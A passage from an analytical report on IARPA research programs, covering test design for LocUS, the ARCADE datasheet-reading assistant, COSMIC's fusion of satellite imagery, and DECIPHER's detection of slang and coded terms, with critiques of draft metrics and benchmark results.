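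Changing the tests also makes scores hard to compare over time, as new languages did in MATERIAL. If a team scores 70% in month 6 and 65% in month 9, its system may have got worse or the questions may have got harder. Repeating a fixed set of hidden questions in each test would help show which happened, but COSMIC's plans do not mention doing this.

### From a hidden test to the field

A good score on a hidden test is fairly strong evidence that software can handle new examples like those in the test without its developers present. How far this carries over to an analyst's work depends first on how closely the examples resemble that work. Two programs' choices of examples make their tests more realistic. MATERIAL's testers included types of text and speech missing from the training data, according to IARPA (2018). LocUS will use clips that vary in length, blur and sound quality, with the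 metadata removed.

If a team uses a commercial model trained on much of the public internet, the training data could include a hidden test video or a satellite image of the same place, even if the team has not seen either. LocUS's testers plan to collect their own material, which should reduce this problem if they film it themselves but not if they take it from social media. Repeated tests can also leak information, because a team that gets detailed results every three months can gradually fit its system to the test. The testers therefore need new data each time, particularly in LocUS, where they may give teams the test data after each event.

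People who learn that the tool can locate a video from its sound could remove the soundtrack or add a misleading one. No test set can include their reactions, so a score from 2027 could overstate how well the tool works on their videos a year later.

Tests without human operators also leave out the analyst, who may catch the software's mistakes or trust answers they should have doubted. MATERIAL's judges covered part of this, but they decided whether a document was relevant, and no operation depended on their answers. Before relying on one of these tools, an agency could run it alongside its current method for a few months and count the correct answers and false leads each produced and the hours of work each took.

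## ARCADE: an assistant for choosing circuit components

An engineer designing a circuit board has to choose every component on it, from the processor to the connectors. Manufacturers publish a datasheet for each component, two to several hundred pages long, that lists its electrical ratings, pins and operating conditions. ARCADE's assistant would read these datasheets, answer engineers' questions about them and recommend components.

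Mistakes in choosing components are expensive. Remaking a faulty board costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes weeks to months of delay, according to *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), a paper on commercial software for checking circuit designs.

A search engine would return documents that mention "voltage regulator", and distributors' websites let engineers filter parts by voltage, current or size. ARCADE's assistant would also have to consider the rest of the design, use information that appears only in graphs, and cite the datasheet behind each suggestion.

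ARCADE's assistant would not design the circuit. IARPA's draft excludes research on placing components and laying out the board, and the three tasks end once the engineer has chosen a part. Other researchers are automating the later steps. *pcbGPT* (2026) describes software that turns plain-language requirements into a schematic, the diagram of a circuit's parts and their connections. *HWE-Bench* (2026) is a test built from 300 open-source hardware projects. A model starts roughly where ARCADE's assistant would finish, with the requirements and the chips' datasheets, and must produce the full list of connections.

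A larger field uses AI to design the chips themselves. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) records complaints from experts at a December 2024 workshop that chip-design data are scarce and often private. ARCADE starts with better access to data because manufacturers publish most datasheets openly.

### Getting specifications out of datasheets

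Suppose an engineer is building a battery-powered sensor and needs a voltage regulator, a part that turns the battery's changing voltage into a steady 3.3 volts. The regulator must supply 500 milliamps when the sensor transmits. The sensor draws only 30 milliamps most of the time, and the regulator should be at least 85% efficient at that load. The regulator also has to be less than 3 millimeters wide.

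ARCADE must first read the datasheets, before anyone asks a question, and store their contents in a searchable form. Output voltage, maximum current and size are usually in tables, but efficiency at 30 milliamps is probably only on a graph. Under the draft, teams must handle both tables and graphs, and must be able to add a revised datasheet or remove an old one without starting again.

A model that reads a whole datasheet in one pass can miss an important entry. The system in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) therefore splits each document into pieces and keeps the table headings with each piece, since a number like "500" can't be interpreted without its row and column. It leaves out figures, so it could not answer the question about efficiency if the answer is only on a graph.

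*Automated HEMT Model Construction from Datasheets via Multi-Modal Intelligence and Prior-Knowledge-Free Optimization* (2025) does include graphs, from datasheets for a type of high-speed transistor. One model finds the text, tables and images on each page, a language model picks out the relevant ones, and specialized models turn those into numbers. The researchers added the first step because general-purpose PDF tools often lost information.

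The software that Dumont and colleagues built, which companies already use, divides the work similarly. One AI agent chooses the useful pages, another extracts the specifications, and a third scores the result out of ten. If the score is too low, the system looks for another copy of the datasheet, making up to five attempts. The score mostly reflects completeness, with 40% for coverage of the pins' functions, so a complete but inaccurate extraction might still pass. IARPA plans to measure accuracy directly, as the percentage of key data points that a system extracts correctly.

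### Finding parts that fit

ARCADE's second task is retrieval. The system has to turn the engineer's request into conditions on voltage, current, width and efficiency, then find the parts that meet them.

*AaLLM* (2026), a system for designing analog circuits, combines search by meaning with exact keyword search because searching by meaning alone often confuses technical terms such as the abbreviations CMRR and PSRR. Both measure how well a part rejects unwanted signals, but CMRR is for noise common to two inputs and PSRR is for noise from the power supply, so results about CMRR don't help an engineer who wants a regulator with high PSRR.

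The next step is to check each candidate against the conditions. The system in *From Natural Language to Real Schematics* (2026) draws up a "selection contract" for each position in a power circuit that lists the ratings a part must have there. It searches local catalogs, datasheets and live data from the distributor Mouser. A language model interprets passages with no fixed format, and the software checks each interpretation against the original text and fixed rules.

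The contract also covers the kind of guarantee behind each figure. This matters for the sensor because efficiency curves usually show typical behavior, which the manufacturer may not guarantee for every unit. Some units of a part with a typical efficiency of 86% could fall below 85%.

The precision and recall scores will depend partly on how many of the top results the testers count. If the library has eight suitable regulators, even a perfect system can find only five of them in its first five results, a recall of 62.5%. In its first ten results, its precision is at most 80%, because only eight can be suitable. Averages across queries could therefore be misleading unless the testers also report how many suitable parts each query had.

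To calculate recall, the testers also need to know every suitable part in the library. They could check voltage or width by running an exact filter on a checked table, but to check efficiency at 30 milliamps, someone would have to read the curve of every remaining candidate.

### Reading between the points of a curve

Suppose the system has stored two points from one regulator's efficiency curve: 80% at 10 milliamps and 90% at 100 milliamps. To estimate the efficiency at 30 milliamps, it has to interpolate, which means working out a value between known points. IARPA kept this requirement when it opened the call in April. The draft measures the result by its relative error:

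Interpolation error = |generated answer − true answer| ÷ true answer

The simplest method is to draw a straight line between the points. Thirty milliamps is 20/90 of the way from 10 to 100, so the estimate is 80 + 10 × 20/90, or 82.2%. If the true efficiency is 86%, the error is 3.8 ÷ 86, or 4.4%.

Datasheets often plot the load on a logarithmic scale, on which the distance from 10 to 100 equals the distance from 100 to 1,000. On that scale, 30 is about 48% of the way from 10 to 100, so a straight line on the printed graph gives 84.8%, with an error of 1.4%.

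| Method | Estimated efficiency | Interpolation error | Estimated power loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, ordinary scale | 82.2% | 4.4% | 21 milliwatts |
| Straight line, logarithmic scale | 84.8% | 1.4% | 18 milliwatts |
| True value | 86.0% | 0% | 16 milliwatts |

Both estimates are below 85%, so the assistant would leave out a part that meets the requirement, even though both errors look small. The first estimate also overstates the wasted power by about a third. A low average interpolation error is therefore not enough to show that the assistant chooses well. It would be safer for the assistant to include parts close to the limit and tell the engineer that the figure is an estimate.

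### The chat assistant and its trust score

The third task is to build a chat window where the engineer can describe the design, ask for parts and check the citations. It can be a separate program that doesn't connect to the engineer's design software.

IARPA plans to measure how much time the assistant saves. If finding a regulator takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes with the assistant, the reduction is 75%, though the 15 minutes should include checking the answer. Another measure, "semantic accuracy", is the share of the engineer's specifications that the assistant interprets and applies correctly. One example specification in the draft is "low power consumption", which could mean consumption when the part is active or when it is idle. The testers would have to decide which meaning counts as correct, or whether the assistant should ask.

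The "trust interaction score" is a weighted average of three percentages:

- Transparency is the share of recommendations that come with a clear rationale and traceable sources.
- Observability is the share of recommendations for which the user can review and audit the decision trail.
- Adaptability is one minus the average number of rounds of feedback the system needs, divided by the maximum allowed.

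Suppose a system scores 90% for transparency and 80% for observability, and needs an average of two rounds of feedback out of a maximum of five. Its adaptability is 1 − 2/5, or 60%. The draft gives no weights, but with equal ones the trust score would be about 77%. If the testers allowed ten rounds instead of five, the same system's trust score would be about 83%.

None of the three parts of the score depends on whether the recommendation is right. A system that misreads a curve but cites the correct datasheet still gets full marks for transparency. A system could even score well on adaptability by giving in quickly to a mistaken engineer. The score measures whether engineers have what they need to check an answer, which is useful, but not whether they do check it. The testers could measure that by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the engineers catch.

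### A speed measure that rewards errors

The draft makes a mistake in defining "quality adjusted throughput", which is meant to combine speed and accuracy when the system adds documents to its database. It defines the measure as the average time per document multiplied by one minus the defect rate, which is the proportion of required fields that the system gets wrong.

If two systems each take 10 seconds per document, one with no errors scores 10 and one that gets half the fields wrong scores 5. The score is a time, so lower is better, and the less accurate system appears twice as fast. A system that got every field wrong would score zero, the best possible result.

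This is probably a mistake. Multiplying by one minus the defect rate would make sense if throughput were measured in documents per second. The accurate system would then score 0.1 and the inaccurate one 0.05. Dividing the time by the same factor would also work, giving 10 seconds and 20 seconds.

It is unclear whether the final announcement corrects the formula. IARPA invited bidders to suggest other metrics. Its current web page for ARCADE lists no metrics, and Sweetspot's summary of the final program attachment mentions metrics without defining them. The draft also includes a separate measure of extraction accuracy, which would reveal a system that makes many errors. But a team that tuned its software to this formula would have a reason to accept more errors.

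The draft sets no minimum score for any ARCADE measure, so teams would not know how good their systems have to be even if the formula were corrected.

### How well current models read graphs

The most useful recent evidence on graphs comes from biology. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI models on 1,119 questions about figures in 1,066 biology preprints. Each question asked for one value from a figure, and the researchers calculated the correct answer from data the preprints' authors had released.

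The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the correct value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%. The other 15 models' scores also fell by 11 to 24 percentage points under the 2% limit. In the regulator example, both estimates would pass at 5% and the better one at 2%, but either would lead the assistant to reject a suitable part.

Many of the errors came from estimating positions between axis labels. One bar stood at 4.99 on a scale whose last label was 4, and eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4. The models also often had trouble with logarithmic scales, which is a problem for reading efficiency curves.

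*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) reports that models also tend to misread sharp spikes and drops in a line, repeating the same value or following a smoother trend. Some regulators switch operating modes at light loads, which can put a sudden step in the efficiency curve close to where the sensor engineer needs to read it.

ARCADE's teams could use specialized software to read graphs. *LinePilot Digitizer* (2026) matches positions in the image to values on the axes, then follows each line by its color. This would suit a clean color graph, but many older datasheets are in black and white.

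Graphs in datasheets may be harder to read than those Zhang and colleagues used. Their method for writing questions favored large, uncrowded marks, whereas a voltage regulator's efficiency graph often has several curves close together, one for each input voltage. But datasheets from one manufacturer tend to share a style, which a team could train its system to read.

Tables are much easier for AI to read than figures. When Zhang and colleagues gave an AI coding agent the source tables instead of the figures, its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.4% and its cost fell by 72%. ARCADE's teams should use a table wherever one exists, and read curves only for values that appear nowhere else.

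### What general models can already do

Current models can probably handle much of the text side of ARCADE. The software that Dumont and colleagues describe finds datasheets, compares them with a design and posts comments that link to its sources. It usually checks a ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components in less than 20 minutes. Large companies use it regularly, which suggests that engineers find it helpful, but the paper gives no accuracy figures and comes from the company that sells the software.

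Other projects use datasheets for related tasks. *Advanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Parameter Extraction from Documents Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2025) used a language model to find the parameters in a datasheet that engineers need to simulate a component. *DS2Agent* (2026) turns each datasheet into a reusable software agent that answers questions about the device, models its behavior and helps write the code that controls it.

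Tests of circuit knowledge are more limited. *MuaLLM* (2025), which describes an assistant for searching circuit research, had to use 250 questions written by hand because no standard set existed. *MMCircuitEval* (2025) takes its questions about specifications from only 42 datasheets and excludes questions judged too hard for existing models, so a high score would overstate how well a model copes with difficult datasheets.

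So a team could plausibly assemble a decent ARCADE assistant from existing methods for text and tables. The remaining research would be to read curves accurately and to show that errors in one task do not carry over unnoticed into the next. Such an assistant could conflict with IARPA's rule against proposals that merely combine existing software, but a team could satisfy the rule by working on reading curves.

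### Closed networks, cost and unusual parts

IARPA wants teams to explain how their systems could run on a closed network. This is feasible, since Dumont and colleagues offer a version that customers can install on their own servers with their own language model. But their usual system can fetch datasheets from the web, and the system in *From Natural Language to Real Schematics* relies partly on live distributor data. On a closed network, someone would have to bring in updates regularly, or the assistant could recommend a discontinued part.

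The choice of model is a bigger constraint. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, models from Chinese developers that usually release their models for download did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Within the 5% limit, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 62.5%, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash 60.2% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 47.0%. A US intelligence agency might also refuse to install a Chinese model. Instead, a US developer could agree to run its model inside the agency's network, or a team could train a smaller model just for graphs.

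The cost looks manageable. If 30,000 datasheets have ten graphs each, and the system reads ten points from each graph, it would make three million readings. At GPT-5.6 Sol's average of about 1 cent per question, these would cost about $30,000. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model that scored 83.8%, would cost about $3,400. Reading several points in one request could reduce both costs.

Errors would be the bigger problem. If GPT-5.6 Sol read datasheets as accurately as biology figures, about 375,000 of those readings would be off by more than 5%, far too many for people to find and correct by hand. A team could have the system read each curve twice and flag disagreements, or reread the curves of the few parts it is about to recommend.

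Published evidence is scarcest for unusual parts. IARPA's test library will include electromechanical components, such as relays and switches, whose datasheets may rely on mechanical drawings. In its May answers to bidders, the government confirmed that the library would also include complex devices. The draft favors systems that adapt to new kinds of components and data, and the testers could check for this ability by holding back whole categories of parts until the final test.

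## COSMIC: monitoring a place from scattered satellite images

In one week, an analyst watching a remote airfield for signs of expansion might get a sharp black-and-white photo from one satellite, a color image taken at a low angle from another, two images spoiled by clouds, and a nighttime radar image. The analyst may also have weather data and a local building permit. COSMIC's teams would combine all of this into one record of the airfield. AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, could then search the record to answer the analyst's questions.

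IARPA calls such a record "pseudo-persistent data". It contains images and other location data that several sensors collected at different times and resolutions. A user can question it as a single source, for example by asking whether large-scale construction is under way in an area. The sensors still observe the airfield only now and then, and software predicts part of what they missed, although IARPA wrote in its draft that the record "allows for constant monitoring".

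Continuous surveillance keeps a sensor on a place at all times, such as a video camera on a drone circling the airfield. A pseudo-persistent record covers the same hours with a few real observations and some predictions. An ordinary image archive leaves the gaps between observations empty and keeps each image in its original format.

A geospatial foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on satellite data from many places and then adapt to tasks such as mapping floods or crops. It can learn what airfields generally look like, but it has no information about a particular airfield on a particular day without images from that day. A COSMIC system could use such a model to process images, but it would also have to store dated observations of each place.

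### Making different images comparable

The draft covers three main kinds of image:

- Panchromatic images record sunlight in one broad band. They are black and white, and usually the sharpest images a satellite can take.
- Multispectral images record several bands of light separately, often including infrared. Healthy plants reflect near-infrared light strongly, so these images can show where someone has cleared vegetation.
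- Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images come from satellites that send out microwaves and record the echoes. SAR works at night and through clouds, but its images contain grainy noise called speckle and are hard for people to read.

A satellite or drone can take any of these images at an angle. If the airfield has a 30-meter control tower and the camera points 30 degrees from straight down, the top of the tower appears about 17 meters from its base. Software that compared this image with one from directly overhead could wrongly detect that the tower had moved.

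IARPA calls making such images comparable "harmonization". This includes alignment, or coregistration, which puts each point on the ground at the same position in every image. Position errors can be large. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, collected 57,157 images from the US Landsat satellites, of which 4,485 were of a lower grade, with errors of up to 15.7 kilometers.

Spectral harmonization corrects for differences in how sensors measure light. Two satellites' "red" bands can cover slightly different wavelengths, and instruments drift as they age. Zhang and colleagues cite past cases in which vegetation only seemed to turn brown because a sensor was degrading, and the Amazon forest only seemed to turn greener because of the viewing angle.

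Images also differ in resolution. Deshpande, COSMIC's program manager, told bidders that current methods reduce sharp images to match coarse ones, which throws away detail. Super-resolution does the opposite and estimates a sharper image from a coarse one, which is riskier. A truck is smaller than a single pixel at 10-meter resolution, so any truck-shaped outline in the sharpened image comes mostly from the model's training.

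Finally, a model can turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes what the image contains. If radar and optical images of the same runway get similar embeddings, one search can find both. A model called CROMA already encodes radar and optical images together, according to *Forecasting Earth Surface Change in Embedding Space* (2026).

Deshpande's case for using AI here is that physics-based methods have reached their limit. They need too much computing to produce enough images, and they often need a person's help with each new sensor or viewpoint.

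### Choosing a foundation model

Deshpande ruled out building a complete new geospatial foundation model, so teams will probably adapt an existing one. Prithvi-EO-2.0, from IBM and NASA, works with 30-meter images from several dates. Google's AlphaEarth Foundations has a finer 10-meter resolution, but *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes AlphaEarth's product as a finished global dataset of embeddings, to which users can't add new images. IARPA excludes any embedding space that can't accept new data, so AlphaEarth could at most provide background.

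Both are too coarse to show individual vehicles. A version of the DINOv3 image model trained on 0.6-meter satellite images is closer to what the airfield analyst needs.

Published results are a poor guide to which model is best. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers and found that 39% released no model weights, the files needed to run a model. The papers used 401 different benchmarks. Two papers tested CROMA on the same task, mapping cashew plantations, and reported scores of 30.1 and 62.2 out of 100. Most repeated results agreed closely, but 47 of 252 differed by at least five points.

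There is even less evidence about change over time, which matters most to COSMIC. *Forecasting Earth Surface Change in Embedding Space* reports that researchers have barely explored how embeddings change from one date to the next. In *Analemma ∞*, López-Cifuentes, Martínez-Ferrer and Bravo Pérez-Villar (2026) compared models on series of satellite images that each covered a growing season. The TESSERA foundation model came first, but a model trained from scratch on monthly summaries beat most of the foundation models. They concluded that information about time probably explained most of the performance. This suggests that keeping every dated image may matter more for COSMIC than the choice of foundation model.

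### Generated images as evidence

COSMIC systems would also produce images that no sensor took. An analyst might want to see last night's radar image as a color photo, or the airfield on a day when clouds hid it. IARPA expects teams to predict images for missing dates, missing bands of light and finer detail, and its draft suggests diffusion models as one method.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its developers have added to real images. To translate a radar image into an optical one, the model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, using the radar image as a guide, until a realistic optical image remains. But many optical images fit the same radar image, because radar echoes do not determine details such as the color of a roof. The model fills in these details from patterns in its training data.

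Do and Kim (2026), in *GeoSET*, trained a translation model on 3.2 million pairs of radar and optical images. Its images were more realistic than those of earlier methods on all six of their tests. They still advise users to treat its outputs as plausible visualizations rather than exact reconstructions. The model also did not work consistently on unfamiliar sensors without further training. This training took only about an hour per dataset, but it required paired images from the new source. Deshpande, however, wants systems that can take in new sensors without retooling.

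In *SAR-TopoGuard*, Sarkar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that translation models add field patterns, road-like lines and water texture that the radar data do not support. In images generated by Pix2Pix, an older model, only about 27% of edge pixels matched edges in the real images. They added a filter that removes fine detail where the radar image shows no edges. The filter raised that share very slightly but also removed some faint but real edges.

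An invented image can mislead an analyst even if most of it is right. Someone who sees a radar image beside a color image generated from it could mistake them for two sources that agree. The invented details will also tend to be ordinary, because the model learned mostly from ordinary places. If a missile shelter looks like a barn on radar, a model trained on farmland will probably draw it as a barn.

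IARPA wants systems to show a confidence figure that reflects the likelihood of hallucinations, meaning invented content. One way to calculate it is to generate several versions of an image and see where they differ. This might work better with a diffusion model than with Pix2Pix. Sarkar and colleagues found that Pix2Pix's versions were almost identical, even though most of their edges were wrong, while a diffusion model's versions differed more.

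Automatic translation can also go wrong before the model generates anything. *GeoNLI* (2026) describes a system that converts any radar satellite image to an optical one before answering questions about it. The system treats an image as radar if it passes any of several checks, including whether its red, green and blue values are nearly equal. A black-and-white satellite photo would pass that check, so the system could replace a real photo with a generated one.

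Generated images are still useful for finding places to check. An older change detector may accept only one type of image. Translating other types into that one would let an analyst run the detector on them, then check the original data wherever it flags a change. It would be safest to store generated images separately, label them wherever they appear, and require agents to cite a real observation for every factual claim.

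### A truck between two satellite passes

Suppose a satellite photographs the airfield at 10 a.m. on Monday and Tuesday. A truck arrives at 2 p.m. on Monday, collects a crate from a hangar, and leaves at 6 p.m. Both photos show an empty parking area.

If the analyst asks for a predicted image for 4 p.m. on Monday, it will most likely show an empty parking area too. The model might add a truck if trucks are common at the airfields in its training data. Neither image would be evidence of what happened, even if it were correct by chance.

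More satellites would improve the chance of seeing the truck. If it could arrive at any hour, one pass a day would have a 4 in 24 chance (about 17%) of catching a four-hour visit. Three evenly spaced passes would raise the chance to 50%, and six would catch every visit if clouds and darkness did not interfere. But many optical satellites pass over a place at about the same local time each day, so a driver who always came in the afternoon could avoid them for months.

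Commercial services have not closed this gap. Satellogic's sales page *Persistent Monitoring at Operational Scale* advertises near-daily images of more than 100 sites for an intelligence agency, but acknowledges that what happens between images "often matters most".

Other evidence could help show what happened between the two photos. A radar satellite that passed at 4 p.m. might record a bright object outside the hangar, a traffic counter on the access road might register one vehicle in each direction, or Tuesday's photo might show fresh tire tracks. The system could then report that a vehicle had probably visited, but not what it carried. Without such evidence, the system should report that neither photo shows a truck and that no sensor observed the airfield in between.

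Some current agents are good at declining to answer when they lack evidence. Zhang and colleagues included 12 questions about periods with too few clear images and asked every model each one three times. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered "insufficient evidence" in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. The gaps in the imagery were visible in these tests. If a COSMIC system filled them with unlabeled predictions, even a careful agent might answer when it should decline.

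### What the draft targets measure

IARPA's draft has seven targets for COSMIC:

| Measure | Draft target | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | 0.95 | How closely a generated image matches a real image that the testers held back |
| Relative edge response | 0.4 | How sharp the edges are in a super-resolved image |
| Change detection F1 | 25% higher | How much better an existing change detector works on harmonized data |
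| Detection time | 25% shorter | How much sooner the detector finds a change |
| Sensor agreement | ±2.5% | How much measurements of the same place vary over time |
| CE90 | 10 meters | How well the images line up |
| Answer accuracy | 0.95 | The share of correct answers to benchmark intelligence questions |

Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small patches and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Radar-to-optical translation scores far below 0.95. In Do and Kim's six tests, no method scored above 0.672, and GeoSET scored between about 0.15 and 0.56. The method that reached 0.672 also produced some of the least realistic images in that test, probably because sharp detail in the wrong place lowers the score more than missing detail does.

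Predicting tomorrow's image from today's should be much easier, since most of a place stays the same. But a system could score well by copying the latest image, even though it would miss every change. A predicted image can also have a high average score despite small errors that matter. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with half-meter resolution, a truck covers about 100 pixels and affects about 450 of the million overlapping patches. An image that left out 100 trucks but was otherwise perfect could still score about 0.955.

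A relative edge response of 0.4 means that about 40% of the change in brightness across an edge happens within one pixel. The measure shows how sharp the image is, but not whether its edges are real.

The F1 target is ambiguous because the 25% rise could be relative or absolute. If a change detector scores 0.60 on unharmonized images, a relative rise would take it to 0.75 and an absolute rise to 0.85. IARPA probably means a relative rise, since it describes the cut in detection time the same way. But F1 cannot exceed 1, so a detector that already scored above 0.80 could never meet a relative target. A radar detector that scored 0.10 on optical images would meet the target by reaching 0.125 but would still be useless. The testers should therefore report the final score as well as the improvement.

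Detection time depends mainly on when a sensor next observes the place. If clouds hide new construction from optical satellites for eight days but a radar satellite passes on day six, a system that can use both cuts detection time from eight days to six, or 25%. A predicted image can't actually shorten detection time, because it contains no new observation.

The target for sensor agreement is useful and fairly strict. If a concrete runway reflects 40% of the light, measurements would have to stay between 39% and 41%. In one test, Zhang and colleagues found that a 5% shift in one satellite's data changed the result of a method they had used to set the correct answers.

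The alignment target, ten meters, is looser. That is 20 pixels in an image with half-meter pixels, more than enough to make a parked truck seem to have moved. Alignment to within ten meters would be accurate enough for spotting a new runway but not for tracking vehicles.

None of the seven targets limits how often a system hallucinates. Deshpande's January slides list hallucination rate among the measures under consideration, so IARPA may have added it later.

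### Agents and change detectors

COSMIC's teams would supply the data, and existing AI tools would use it. IARPA's *COSMIC* web page describes the agents as the work of commercial vendors, and the draft excludes new agents and new change detectors. This conflicts with a report in the trade publication ExecutiveGov that the program would "develop an agentic AI analytic system". Deshpande also ruled out retraining a large model such as Gemini. The government will choose the change detectors for the tests and tell the teams about them.

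An analyst might ask whether construction at the airfield has sped up. The agent would request images from the COSMIC system and run a change detector on them. If the detector accepts only 15-meter-resolution panchromatic images, as in one of Deshpande's examples, the system would convert its images to that format. The agent would then answer and, ideally, show which images it used.

In July 2026, MeriTalk reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps and analyzes images for the US government, wanted commercial AI to find changes that affect its basic maps of the world. Such a tool could eventually use COSMIC's data.

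The best recent evidence on the agents comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave 12 AI models raw satellite data, dating back as far as 1984, on 56 sites. They asked the models 238 questions about changes in forests, water, cities and other land. The models had to remove clouds and reconcile data from different sensors on their own.

Of the questions with enough evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 85.4% correctly in all three attempts. Its average for a single attempt was 88.8%, below COSMIC's target of 95%. The six best models got 92.0% right on questions whose answers they could calculate from the data, such as a trend in vegetation, but only 61.1% on questions for which they first had to map something from the images, such as burned land.

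Some of this success came from general knowledge. Without any satellite data, Opus 5.5 answered 62.1% of the questions that required a calculation, compared with 87.6% with the data. On questions about what was on the ground, four of the 12 models did worse with the data than without it. COSMIC's testers should therefore run their questions without the images as well, or an agent could get credit for guessing that a well-known airfield has expanded.

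The agents also accepted faulty data too readily. The researchers changed the data from one satellite, mostly by up to 20%, while nothing changed on the ground. This made 53.5% of the previously correct answers wrong, and the agent attributed the change to the instrument in only 3.5% of the failed runs. In one run, GPT-6 Sol noted that a second satellite showed no significant decline in vegetation, but still reported a decline.

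COSMIC's approach of correcting each sensor before an agent sees the data makes the agent less likely to mistake a faulty instrument for a real change. But an error COSMIC introduces could mislead every agent that uses its data. The system should therefore keep the original measurements alongside the corrected ones so that agents can compare them.

Agents can also learn to trace their answers to specific observations. *OSGR* (2026) describes a method for this that raised accuracy by about 26% over an existing agent using the same model, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini is old, and a stronger model might gain less, but an analyst would still benefit from seeing which images support an answer.

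Even a very good agent will get questions that the data can't answer. One of Deshpande's examples is "How many tanks are there in Ukraine?" Satellite images don't show tanks inside buildings, may show decoys, and can show the same tank twice if it moves between passes. An honest answer would be a range, with dates and a list of the areas that no satellite covered.

### Phones and security cameras

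Deshpande's slides list cell phones and security cameras among the possible image sources. But the draft excludes approaches that need "non-cooperative real time augmentation" of the data, for example with "opportunistic data" from sensors in handheld devices, computers or cars.

The two are compatible if the draft's exclusion mainly covers live data taken without the owner's cooperation. A photo that someone gives to the government, or footage that a security camera's owner agrees to share, would then be acceptable. A system that can use phone images but works without them would also be acceptable, since the draft excludes only approaches that require such data. A system that depended on a live feed from strangers' phones would be out of scope.

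Public posts are harder to classify, because a traveler who posts a photo of the airfield has not agreed to help an intelligence agency, but the photo is also not a live feed from the phone's sensors. IARPA called the list of sources "notional", so the tests may not include phone images.

The exclusion would not keep all phone data out of COSMIC, because the draft accepts traffic data, and commercial traffic services often estimate speeds from the movements of phones and cars. Those estimates usually combine many devices, but on a quiet road to a remote airfield they could reflect a single driver.

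## DECIPHER: finding and defining slang, jargon and coded terms

DECIPHER would help analysts with messages that they can read or hear but not fully understand. *Ukraine decodes Russian 'carrots' and 'tea bags' chatter to save lives* (Kullab, 2024) describes how Ukrainian forces listen in on Russian military radio, where "carrots" and "tea bags" are code. A translator could translate "carrots" correctly and still not know what the speaker wanted.

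Search tools have the same weakness. IARPA's MATERIAL program let analysts search foreign-language text in English, but a query about weapons would not match a message that refers to them only as vegetables. According to IARPA's *DECIPHER* (2026), the new program should find such terms in text and speech and propose probable definitions. HIATUS, a program announced in ODNI's *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022), instead tries to work out who wrote a text.

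### What counts as specialized language

The Sociable's *US spy tech agency IARPA 'DECIPHER' program to make sense of new slang* (2026) quotes the definition of specialized language in IARPA's draft. A word or phrase qualifies if its possible meanings are hard to tell apart, if people use it to hide what they mean, or if a typical non-expert can't easily find an accurate translation or explanation. The definition therefore depends on the reader as well as the word, and a slang term could stop qualifying once dictionaries explain it.

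The definition covers four rather different kinds of term:

| Kind | Example | What the software has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| New slang | "Unalive", for killing or suicide | The meaning of a word that is not in the dictionary |
| Professional jargon | "Demurrage", a charge for delaying a ship | The meaning of a rare word that specialists know well |
| Ambiguous acronym | "SAR", for synthetic aperture radar or search and rescue | Which of several known meanings fits |
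| Ordinary word used as code | "Carrots", on Russian military radio | That the word has a hidden meaning, and what it is |

Some terms belong to more than one kind. The Sociable's writer remembers teenagers typing "PAW" in instant messages to warn friends that their parents were watching. "PAW" is both an acronym and a code, and in lower case it is an ordinary word. As the example suggests, people have many innocent reasons to hide what they mean.

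Ordinary words used as code are the hardest terms for software to find. Software can at least notice an unknown word or a string of capitals. "Carrots" is in every dictionary, but the dictionary definition is wrong for this message, and the only clue is the speaker's odd use of the word.

### Finding the terms

DECIPHER's first task is to find specialized language in a large collection. The simplest method is to count words. If "demurrage" appears 300 times per million words in a company's emails and twice per million in ordinary text, it is 150 times as common in the emails, and the software flags it. Software can also flag every word missing from its dictionary, which catches a lot of new slang but also typing errors and surnames.

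Counting how often a word appears is a poor way to find coded terms. If smugglers mention carrots three times in 100,000 words and the ordinary rate is ten per million, the word is only three times as common as usual. People exchanging recipes would use it much more often. Counting also fails on very short texts, and The Sociable quotes IARPA as wanting DECIPHER to handle exchanges of only a few text messages. In an exchange of 200 words, a word that appears once has a rate of 5,000 per million, so nearly every noun looks unusually common.

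A language model can instead judge whether a word fits its sentence. The software hides the word and asks the model how likely each possible replacement is. In "load five ___ and fire", the model might give "shells" a probability of one in ten and "carrots" one in a million. Researchers often convert these figures to "surprisal":

Surprisal = −log₂(probability)

"Shells" has a surprisal of about 3 bits and "carrots" about 20, so "carrots" stands out.

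Embeddings provide a similar check if the model computes a separate embedding for each use of a word from the surrounding sentence. The embedding of "carrots" in a recipe should be close to that of "onions", and in a firing order it should be further away.

Both methods will also flag many jokes, metaphors and mistakes, because these are surprising too. Surprisal can also fall before the analyst knows what a term means. Once a model has processed several messages about loading carrots, the next one will have lower surprisal. The software should therefore score each sentence with and without the earlier messages.

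A large language model could also do the whole task if told to list the terms that an outsider would not understand. This is the most flexible method, and the analyst could ask for only the terms relevant to smuggling. It would be expensive to run on millions of messages, so a team would probably use counting and surprisal to choose which messages the large model reads. Terms that those filters missed would never reach the large model. Because coded messages are rare in most collections, most of the messages the filters select will be innocent.

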